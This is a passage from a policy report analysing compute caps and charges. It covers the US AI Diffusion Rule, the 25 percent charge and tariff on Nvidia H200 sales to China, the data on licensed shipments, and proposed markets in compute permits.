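Researchers have found little evidence that Europe's carbon price has pushed production to places without one, a problem known as carbon leakage. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (2024), Jonathan Colmer and colleagues compared French manufacturers inside and outside the European carbon market. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14 to 16 percent, with no detectable fall in output and no sign that they had moved production to unregulated firms or countries. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan studied trade flows in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (2019) and found no evidence that the carbon price had increased imports.

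These findings come mostly from years when permits were cheap and industry received many of them for free, so they do not show how an €80 price would affect a steelmaker that had to buy every permit. Free permits discourage relocation only if a company loses them when it closes or shrinks its plant, since otherwise it could keep them and produce elsewhere.

At the start of 2026, the EU began to gradually replace free permits with a border charge. Importers of goods such as steel and cement pay for the emissions from making them, so foreign producers lose their advantage within the EU. The charge helps European exporters less, because they still compete abroad with producers who pay nothing. The July proposal would slow the change by restoring some of the free permits that industries were due to lose.

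A border charge works because the goods come back to the country that made the rule. When a restricted buyer rents chips in a third country, nothing has to cross the regulator's border, so the regulator would have to apply its rule to the chip seller or the cloud company.

### How compute differs from carbon

Christoph uses the carbon markets to argue that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". That is plausible for carbon, where even a low price prevented some emissions and did little harm, but less certain for compute, because a badly designed permit market could direct chips to the wrong buyer.

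Companies can trade carbon permits freely because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas the harm a chip can do depends on who uses it. The court that rejected the sulphur rule faced a milder version of this problem, because sulphur harms the places downwind, and the government responded by limiting trade between states. A compute regulator worried about who uses the chips would have to approve each buyer, which would make its permits harder to trade.

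A market in permits for frontier training would also have far fewer buyers than the European carbon market, which covers more than 10,000 installations. Companies in the European market traded about twelve times as many tonnes in 2025 as they emitted. Ten bidders bought almost 90 percent of the permits sold at auction that year, but many of them were banks and traders that supply permits to industrial companies, and ESMA found no significant problem with the market's integrity. In an auction of permits for frontier training, the ten largest bidders could make up most of the industry.

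The regulator's forecasts would also be much worse than Europe's, whose first cap failed because of an error of 3 or 4 percent. A regulator who expected sales of AI computing power to keep growing at their 2023 rate would have overestimated the next year's sales by a factor of 2.4. If growth sped up instead, the regulator could easily underestimate sales and set a much tighter cap than planned. Verified records of who has how much compute would help the regulator establish a starting point, which Europe lacked in 2005, but wouldn't help it predict growth.

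Better chips and software also keep changing what a unit of compute can do, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect from one year to the next. A cap on installed TPP would have had to fall by more than 40 percent in one year to offset the rise in agentic work per unit that Li found. The EU's emissions cap is falling by 4.3 percent a year, and European governments are already negotiating over how much to slow that decline after 2030.

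## What happened when the United States capped chips by country?

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the United States issued a quota on AI chips that covered most of the world's countries. The Trump administration dropped it in May, two days before companies had to comply. As a result, the quota left no prices or sales to study, unlike import quotas and carbon markets. But its rules are detailed enough to work out who would probably have gained from it.

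### How the allocations worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, set the quota in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could install chips in any of those countries without a license if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained almost completely shut out. Every other country, including both India and Switzerland, got the same allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027.

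Applicants had to attach a purchase order for the actual number of chips, and BIS counted the TPP of the licensed chips against the country's allocation. It would normally approve applications until the country reached its allocation, and refuse them after that. Licenses generally lasted a year. Chips that broke or left the country no longer counted against the allocation. A government that gave the United States security assurances could get up to twice the standard allocation.

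Small orders did not count towards the cap. Any company outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Thirty companies in one country that used this exception in full would together have imported more in one year than the country's allocation for three. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) warned in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that people diverting chips to China could keep their orders below the limit.

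The cap also ignored weaker chips, generally counting only those with a TPP of at least 4,800, or somewhat less if the chip packed its computing power into a small area. Nvidia's H20 fell outside the cap, so a company could have imported any number of H20s to run large models. This would have given some buyers a reason to choose worse chips, unlike the cap on Japanese cars, which had pushed sellers towards better models.

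*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calculates that the same allocation would have covered only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, and describes the cap as shrinking over time. The cap was fixed in TPP, so only the country's share of the world's new compute would have shrunk. At recent growth rates, that share would have fallen by more than four fifths between the first year and the third if the country had spread its allocation evenly over the three years.

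### Larger allowances for validated operators

A data center operator could avoid the national cap by becoming a "validated end user". To qualify, it needed approval from four government departments and had to follow strict rules on cybersecurity, staff vetting, shipping and Chinese suppliers. The status had two versions, national and universal.

| Route into a middle-group country | Who could use it | Limit, in H100s | Uses up the country's allocation? |
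|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary license | Any company not from an embargoed country | About 50,000 per country through 2027 | Yes |
| Small-order exception | Any company not from an embargoed country | About 1,700 per company per year | No |
| National validated end user | Any approved company not from an embargoed country | Per company in each country: 100,000 by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026, 320,000 in 2027 | No |
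| Universal validated end user | Approved companies from the United States and the 18 allies | 7 percent of the company's own AI compute in any one country, 25 percent in the whole group | No |

BIS set the limits for national operators about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Even so, a single approved operator could have held more than six times as much compute in 2027 as all the country's users of ordinary licenses combined.

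The universal status was even more valuable to a large company, because the limits were percentages of the company's total compute. A cloud company with 2 million H100-equivalents worldwide could have installed 140,000 in one middle-group country, nearly three times that country's allocation, while a company with 200,000 could have installed only 14,000. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States, which the largest ones already did.

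Oracle, a smaller American cloud company, had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. If all of that counted as AI compute, Oracle would have needed about $93 billion of it worldwide to stay within the 7 percent limit. Patel and colleagues called the rule "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, though they also calculated that Microsoft's plans would take it up to the limit in Malaysia. The percentages favoured the biggest companies, but that is not evidence that those companies wrote them.

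### Who would have kept the rent?

The imaginary country at the start of this report had a cap of 50,000 chips, about the size of a real allocation. The cap raised the price of a chip from $30,000 to $45,000 and created a rent of $750 million. BIS issued licenses for free, so none of that rent would have gone to the American government.

The exceptions would have reduced the rent and moved some of it to cloud companies. Suppose validated American operators install another 40,000 chips in the country and lease them to the same customers. With 90,000 chips available, one more chip is worth $33,000. The rent on the 50,000 licensed chips falls to $150 million, and the American operators earn $120 million above their costs on the other 40,000. If they install 50,000, the rent disappears. Customers could also have kept using American models hosted in data centers abroad, which would have limited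 what anyone could charge for local computing.

Local importers might not have kept their share, because Nvidia could have charged more in countries where the cap was tight. Importers there could not legally bring in chips from a third country without a license. Permit auctions raise so little money when one seller dominates for the same reason.

BIS was, in effect, offering access to chips it had made scarce in exchange for better security. It wrote that the allocations would encourage companies to meet the conditions for validated status. In the example, the operators would accept up to $120 million in additional security costs to bring in their 40,000 chips. But validated status becomes less valuable as more operators qualify, because every chip they install makes the cap less of a constraint.

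CSIS expected companies to receive ordinary licenses on a first-come, first-served basis. One company could have used up a country's allocation until 2028 by installing 13,000 GB300s, which Patel and colleagues estimate would cost roughly $1 billion. Other companies therefore had a reason to order chips before they needed them. CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s cost about $1.25 billion. If computation kept getting cheaper at the same rate as it has been, the same TPP would cost about $720 million two years later. Companies that bought early just to secure their place would have wasted up to $530 million in total, much as Krueger's importers built factories to qualify for licenses.

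The purchase-order requirement would have only partly discouraged speculative applications, since an order could be conditional on getting the license. The timetable made the race worse because shipments counted towards the cap from January, while the license requirement did not apply until May. A company that hurried could use up its country's allocation without applying for a license. BIS could have avoided much of this by releasing a third of each allocation every year. It did release the national operators' allowances in stages.

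CSIS predicted that governments would decide which of their companies got chips. That would have stopped the race to order, but companies would then have competed for their governments' favour.

Countries could not trade their allocations either. Trade could have helped one country build a cluster large enough for frontier training, which BIS wanted to prevent. But trade between equally risky countries would not have increased the risk of chips being diverted to China, which was BIS's other worry.

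### The arguments over the rule

BIS argued that sending advanced chips or models to any foreign country, even an ally, increases the risk of theft or diversion. It cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. It also accepted that other countries needed large amounts of compute to benefit from AI, and that American companies might have to build abroad to keep their lead. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added the commercial aim of having the world's AI run "on American rails".

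Nvidia said that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, and complained that it covered technology already found in gaming computers. The complaint about gaming technology was weak, because BIS had extended an existing exception so that chips not designed or marketed for data centers could go to any middle-group country without a license. Nvidia's broader claim is harder to judge. Patel and colleagues thought that total chip shipments might not fall much, because American cloud companies would buy the chips instead and install them at home or abroad. In that case, the main losers would have been local operators and the companies building data centers for them.

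Oracle's Ken Glueck argued in three posts against the rule that it would hand much of the world market to Chinese companies. CSIS replied that China could not fill the gap soon, because Huawei's chips were one to two generations behind and China would need most of them itself. It cited a forecast that by the end of 2025 China would have produced 1.8 million of Huawei's main AI chips, while American companies would have 14.3 million chips installed in the United States that were more powerful than Huawei's. CSIS was more worried about the long run, when countries that resented their status under the rule might develop their own mid-range chips or build on Chinese open models.

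Many governments resented the caps. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that EU officials feared losing access to chips. According to the law firm Steptoe, Poland and Israel were among the allies angry at their placement.

Defenders of the rule replied that the caps would affect few countries, since the United States and the 18 allies already had more than three quarters of the world's AI data center capacity. But the caps would have severely restricted some countries, such as Malaysia, whose data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. Other countries would have gained, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had needed a license for any advanced chip since 2023. The rule would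 have let their companies place small orders without one.

### Rescission without results

On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was abandoning the policy mainly because the requirements would have burdened American companies, held back innovation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The older license requirements for the Gulf states stayed in place, as O’Melveny's *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025) points out.

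GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect because BIS had only begun to repeal it. GAO also concluded that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress.

Nobody knows whether the caps would have reduced smuggling, raised prices or pushed buyers towards Huawei. Sales in early 2025 are weak evidence, because buyers may have been rushing to order before May or waiting to see what the new administration would do. The other evidence is forecasts, public comments and lobbying, mostly from people with a stake in the outcome. Even independent forecasts deserve caution. CSIS thought the Trump administration would more likely than not keep the rule and expand it, but it dropped the rule.

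### Chips in exchange for investment

The administration turned to individual deals. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar they spent on it at home.

In February 2026, the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule that would have turned this approach into a general policy. It would have required American permission for almost every export of AI chips, including those to allies, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have received quick approval. Operators of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose how they used them and admit American inspectors. Freifeld, who saw a draft document, reported for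 Reuters that foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their governments. For 200,000 or more, the department was considering requiring either investment in American data centers or security guarantees. According to Tom's Hardware, the largest projects would have needed both.

These thresholds were much higher than the Biden caps. Measured in TPP, 1,000 GB300s are more than twice the old small-order exception, and 200,000 are about 15 times a country's entire allocation. But a charge that begins at a threshold gives buyers a reason to stay just below it. The top tier applied to chips that one organization installed in one country, so a buyer might have avoided it by splitting a project between two owners or two countries.

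Compulsory investment works like a fee, but its cost to the buyer is hard to measure. Tom's Hardware calculates that dollar-for-dollar matching would have doubled buyers' costs. This is an overestimate, because the investor owns a data center that earns money. If a company must put $10 billion into American data centers and earns two percentage points less a year than it would have elsewhere, the requirement costs it $200 million a year. If it was planning to invest there anyway, the requirement costs it nothing. Wealthy Gulf funds could meet such a condition much more easily than a company that had to borrow the money.

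A fee would have raised money for the Treasury, whereas matched investment would have expanded computing capacity in the United States. Matched investment suits a government that cares about its lead over other countries, but it doesn't limit how much compute a rich buyer can acquire.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026. An official said it had always been preliminary, and a former official told Reuters that the administration was probably divided over how to combine AI dominance with national security. The department had already ruled out a return to the Biden rule, which it called burdensome.

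According to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), BIS finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and also restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction, so a Malaysian cloud company now needs a license for chips that an American competitor can install in the same city without one.

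## What happened when the United States sold access for a share of revenue?

The country caps would have left the rent from scarce chips with whoever got a license. The Trump administration tried to take some of that rent for the government on chip sales to China. It announced a 15 percent share of revenue in August 2025 and a 25 percent share that December. Nvidia says it never paid the first. The second became an import tariff. Nvidia sold only a fraction of the chips it was licensed to sell, so the tariff probably raised far less than it would have if Nvidia had sold them all.

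### How Trump and Nvidia settled on a rate

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China, although the company had designed the chip to comply with earlier export rules. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that officials reversed the decision three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China.

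On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, this time for a 25 percent share of revenue. This was a much bigger concession because the H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, more than six times that of the H20, and more memory than either.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the bargaining in an interview with leaders of two House committees on 1 December 2026. He spoke under oath, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). In the exchange quoted in Cameron's *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (2026), Huang said that Trump "started at 50 percent", that he suggested 15 in response, and that the president decided on 25.

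Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, testified the next day. Gooding reports in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* that Teter recalled the president "casting around" and asking what would happen if he added a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent. On these accounts, the rate came from haggling over how much Nvidia could afford, not from an estimate of the harm each additional chip might do.

Nvidia could probably have paid a larger share. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that Huang told lawmakers it would be very difficult to make a profit at 50 percent. But Nvidia as a whole keeps more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. If the H200 earns a similar margin, a 50 percent share would still leave the company more than 20 cents of each dollar.

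### Why the charge became a tariff

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Supreme Court lets the government charge exporters for a service, but in 1998 it struck down a harbor charge on exported goods because the charge was a percentage of the cargo's value, which had little to do with how much an exporter used the harbor. A revenue share has the same weakness, since an official does no more work to license a $40,000 chip than a $20,000 one.

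The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is a second obstacle because it bans fees for considering a license application. The administration would find it hard to argue that Nvidia and AMD volunteered to pay, because the companies must make the payment to get a license.

Teter raised both laws with the administration. As Gooding reports, Teter said Nvidia would not pay because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing", and it paid nothing on the few H20s it shipped. Nvidia's 15 percent share was therefore announced but never collected, so it provides no evidence of how a revenue share affects sales.

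For the H200, the government avoided both bans by changing the chips' route. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, so Nvidia could ordinarily ship them to China without passing through the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that a January 2026 export rule offers easier approval only for chips exported from the United States after an independent laboratory there has tested them. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a license for the same chips shipped from anywhere else.

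A chip bound for China therefore has to enter the United States first, where it incurs a 25 percent import tariff. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from the American technology industry association CCIA, dates the tariff proclamation to 14 January, a day after BIS issued its rule. The tariff and the rule use the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says the order of events was deliberate. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) relays his account that Teter warned against direct payments before the administration devised the tariff.

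The tariff does not apply to most chips that stay in the country. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that it exempts anything imported for American data centers. Importers paid little of the tariff on the roughly $143 billion of computer processing units that entered in the first half of 2026.

That makes the tariff look like an export tax. Its legal basis is Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security, yet it falls mainly on chips that are about to leave the country. The government's best answer is that the duty is due on any covered chip without an exemption when it arrives, whatever happens to it afterwards. A court would choose between these readings only if an importer sued. Nvidia would be the obvious plaintiff, but Huang testified that he had accepted the 25 percent.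 Baranovsky (2026), in *Charted*, notes that the Supreme Court struck down a different set of tariffs in February 2026, but the government still collects those that rest on Section 232.

How much this arrangement raises depends on two details of customs law. Importers can usually claim a refund of duty, called drawback, when they re-export goods, so the charge works only if the government withholds that refund. Revenue also depends on how customs officers value the goods. American officers normally start from the price in the sale that brought the goods into the country. If they use the manufacturer's price to Nvidia instead of Nvidia's price to its Chinese customer, the same rate raises far less money.

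In the earlier example of a monopolist whose chips cost $10,000 each, a 25 percent revenue share raises $2.9 billion. A 25 percent tariff on that cost would be $2,500 per chip, so the seller would ship 375,000 chips and the government would collect about $940 million. A 25 percent tariff can therefore be a much smaller charge than the 25 percent revenue share that Trump announced.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows export taxes but generally bans export quotas, whereas the US Constitution forbids export taxes and American law lets the government restrict exports by quantity. The agreement also limits fees on exporters to roughly the cost of the service they pay for. The import tariff raises a separate problem because the United States promised other countries in the 1990s that it would charge no duty on most chips and computers.

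All of these measures therefore depend on the agreement's security exception, which lets a country protect what it considers its essential security interests. The United States maintains that only the country itself can judge when the exception applies, but World Trade Organization panels have disagreed. China brought a WTO case against the American chip controls in December 2022. Selling export permission for a share of revenue makes a government's security argument harder to believe, because the government had described the same goods as too dangerous to export. This may not matter much in practice, because a country that loses such a case can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has had no members for years.

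### A cap and a charge in one policy

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, as long as they were already on sale in the United States. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* gives the limit as a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. AMD's MI325X is just under it, at about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data center chips are far above it and remain barred.

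The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) summarizes the conditions applicants must meet. They must show that the exports will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory must also check the chips' performance and security.

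The rule also caps a seller's shipments of a product to China at half of its shipments of that product to customers in the United States. The policy thus combines a charge with a cap, and officials can approve any quantity up to the cap, or none. If the cap or the officials hold sales below what Nvidia would choose, the charge only affects how the money is divided, as in the earlier example.

Unlike the fixed allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule, this cap rises and falls with American purchases. China can have at most a third of the two countries' combined purchases of any one product. But the ratio covers only older products, and once American buyers have switched to Blackwell chips, new H200 sales in the United States will add little to China's allowance. The cap also removes the reason to design chips specially for China, because a chip with no American customers, like the H20, would have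 an allowance of zero.

When a cap on sales to China rises with American sales, a seller that reaches the cap has an incentive to discount at home. Suppose Nvidia earns $15,000 on each Chinese sale after the charge. Every additional H200 it sells in the United States raises its Chinese allowance by half a chip, which is worth another $7,500 on top of what the American customer pays. A government that wanted to protect American supply might welcome this, but it also gives the seller partial control over its own cap.

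### Chips requested, licensed and sold

Export license applications are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the export-control law to publish the China records for Nvidia and AMD. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) puts the exact number at 879,868 and reports that Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000, although the Defense Department lists both as alleged Chinese military companies.

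EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". Cameron reports that nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s.

Other figures measure different things. The table compares them and shows how much a 25 percent charge would raise, assuming every chip sold for $30,000.

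| What the figure counts | Chips | 25 percent charge at $30,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by Nvidia, AMD and others | 3.4 million | $25.5 billion |
| Approved by BIS, all models | 879,868 | $6.6 billion |
| Approved by BIS, H200s only | nearly 580,000 | $4.4 billion |
| H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | $4.5 billion |
| Licensed Nvidia sales, quarter to 25 October 2026 | about 80,000 | $0.6 billion |

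The chip count in the last row is estimated from revenue. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data center products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, that quarter. At $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips. The true number is lower if some of the money paid for complete servers.

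Sales before that quarter were tiny. In July 2026, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. BigGo Finance reports that H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter the company reported that month, and that Nvidia wrote off $400 million of unsold H200s.

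The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), also from Reuters, attributes it to two unnamed people. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion, each would have sold for $4,000, which is not believable. Perhaps most of the stock still belonged to Nvidia or its distributors, so the company had not yet counted it as sold. Some of it may have arrived through other channels or under licenses that BIS granted after May. The total is also suspiciously close to the number of H200s that BIS had approved, so the two people may have been describing the number of chips approved rather than the number in stock.

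Even fewer chips reached mainland data centers. AsiaOne reports that several major internet companies each got about 10,000 H200s and intermediaries brought in small additional quantities. If "several" means five or six, perhaps 50,000 or 60,000 licensed chips had arrived by early November. That is roughly a tenth of the H200s BIS approved and less than 2% of the chips companies had asked to sell.

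On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no plans to resume. She was standing in for Huang, who had resigned the week before and was back in the job by the time he testified. Kress gave no reason for the halt. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, saying only in general terms that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market.

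### Which limit held sales down?

The 25 percent charge almost certainly did not hold down sales. In theory, it would hardly discourage a seller with Nvidia's margins, and prices in China suggest that it didn't discourage buyers either. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times as much as a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server. The increase was about $75,000 per chip, ten times what a 25 percent charge adds to a $30,000 chip.

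This price is weak evidence by itself. It comes from one unnamed person in a market where few servers are sold, and a worldwide memory shortage has made all such hardware more expensive. But the gap is so wide that the conclusion holds even if most of the increase has other causes. Chinese companies were short of permission rather than money, since they had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that export rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

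The cap at half of American sales probably did not limit sales to China either. Nvidia needed to sell only about 160,000 H200s to American customers to be allowed to send China the 80,000 or so that it sold there. Sending all 580,000 approved chips would have required at least 1.16 million American sales.

BIS's own review looks stricter because it approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies requested. But the requests probably exaggerate demand. The ban on license fees makes applying free, and a company that expects officials to cut its request has good reason to ask for more than it needs. Krueger's importers behaved similarly. American conditions may still have delayed sales in the first half of 2026, when Nvidia was negotiating the security terms with officials. By the autumn, however, Nvidia had far more approvals than sales, so the number of licenses could not have been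 limiting its sales.

For most of the year, China's government, which controlled imports of the chips, did more than Washington to keep H200s out of Chinese data centers. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the nearest alternative, but it lacks the electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware. In July, officials in Beijing had told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese processors first for inference. The aim was to reduce dependence on American technology and keep customers for domestic chipmakers.

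When the importing country has the tighter limit, a charge by the exporting country affects only who gets the money. Washington could have asked for much more than 25 percent without reducing the number of chips sold, as long as it left Nvidia some profit and the buyers some benefit. Instead, much of the rent probably went to the Chinese companies that had import permission. A company that paid close to last year's price for 10,000 chips would have received chips worth about $750 million more than it paid, at unofficial prices. Importers who received free licenses under earlier import quotas gained in the same way.

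The Chinese government's restraint gives a security agency little assurance, because the government can end it. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding 580,000 H200s would increase that stock by nearly 30 percent, while the 80,000 that Nvidia sold increase it by about 4 percent. If most of the licensed chips are in Hong Kong, American officials can no longer stop them by refusing new licenses, and the Chinese government can let them in whenever it likes.

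### What the Treasury received

Nvidia paid the government nothing under the 15 percent revenue share. When the administration announced the share, analysts at Bernstein Research expected Nvidia to sell about $15 billion of H20s in China by the end of 2025, which would have brought the government more than $2 billion.

Forecasts for the 25 percent charge could be wrong in the same way. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had left behind a Chinese market worth about $100 billion a year. A 25 percent charge on that amount comes to $25 billion, close to the table's figure for all the chips companies requested. The same charge on Nvidia's licensed sales in its best quarter comes to $600 million, and the forecast for the following quarter was zero.

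Actual receipts may be lower than $600 million if customs officers used the manufacturer's price, or higher if hundreds of thousands of chips passed through the United States on their way to Hong Kong. The duty is due on entry, before Nvidia has completed a sale. The Treasury's monthly totals do not separate this tariff from others. Baranovsky shows that the government collected $317.8 billion in customs duties in the 2026 fiscal year before refunds, so $600 million would be about 0.2 percent of the total.

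The revenue estimates failed because they multiplied a tax rate by the size of a market that the US and Chinese governments both controlled. Like Parker's revenue estimates for import quotas, they depended on foreign cooperation, which China withheld.

### The government's stake in approving sales

The main objection to these arrangements is that a government that earns money from each sale has a reason to approve more sales. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said in 2025 that "we shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue". Meeks concluded from Huang's testimony that the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale".

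In the monopoly example, the government collects $2 billion with a cap of 200,000 chips and a 25 percent share. If it raises the cap to 300,000, the price falls from $40,000 to $35,000, but its revenue rises to about $2.6 billion. The extra 100,000 chips bring in about $6,250 each on average, so an official who cares about the budget will be tempted to approve any chip that seems to do less than $6,250 of harm.

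A revenue share can even make the government want more sales than the seller does. Under a 25 percent share, the seller stops at 367,000 chips because it has to pay to make each one. The government pays none of that cost, and its revenue keeps growing until sales reach 500,000. If the government took a share of the seller's profit instead, both would want to stop at the same number, but the government would still gain from every sale up to that point.

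Fixed fees and permit auctions also pay a government to allow more chips, at least up to some number, so the objection is about who decides the quantity. A legislature that wrote a fixed cap into law could attach any charge to it without tempting the officials who issue licenses. Under the January rule, a formula sets the ceiling, which gives some protection, but BIS decides case by case how many chips to allow within it. The tariff revenue goes to the Treasury, not BIS, so the officials who review applications have no budget at stake. The president, who negotiated the rate himself, has more reason to care about the revenue.

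Defenders of the charge can reply that it takes money that would otherwise stay with the seller. In the example, a free cap of 200,000 chips leaves the monopolist with $6 billion in profit, and a 25 percent share moves $2 billion of that to the public without adding chips to the market. Huang called the opportunity to sell in China "a big gift".

That defence depends on what the government would have done without the money. For the H20, the order of events supports it. Officials told Nvidia in July 2025 that it could resume sales, and the 15 percent share appeared only in August, so the share looks like an attempt to profit from a decision they had already made. For the H200, Trump announced the permission and the price together, so nobody outside the White House can say whether he would have allowed the sales without the payment.

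The administration had other reasons to approve the sales. It allowed H200 sales after trade talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Revenue does not appear to have been the administration's main goal, since officials approved only a quarter of the chips requested, kept the ban on Blackwell chips, and tightened the rules on rented computing in November 2026.

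The record does not show that money drove the approvals, but it is a poor test of the objection because the sums were so small. At 25 percent of $30,000, the government would receive $7,500 for each H200, and nobody has published an estimate of the harm per chip to compare with that. The temptation would be larger with newer chips, which cost more and which American officials have so far refused to approve for sale. When lawmakers asked Huang about Blackwell, he said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same 25 percent.

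## How would a market in compute permits work?

The United States has capped chip exports and charged for them, but it has never let companies trade the right to build or use compute. Two proposals from 2026 would allow such trading. One would have governments sell permits to build chips and robots, while the other would have them give away permits for the computation that companies use to serve customers. The free permits would reward efficiency, but the rules as written would not limit the total amount of computation.

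### Selling permits to build

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. The AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting nonprofit that wrote it, calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction.

Participating countries first confine AI-run industry to monitored economic zones and agree to cap production of compute and robots. Governments then auction permits to build compute and robots, and buyers can trade the permits freely. According to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, the American government would pay most of the permit fees to all adults as a "Citizen's Dividend".

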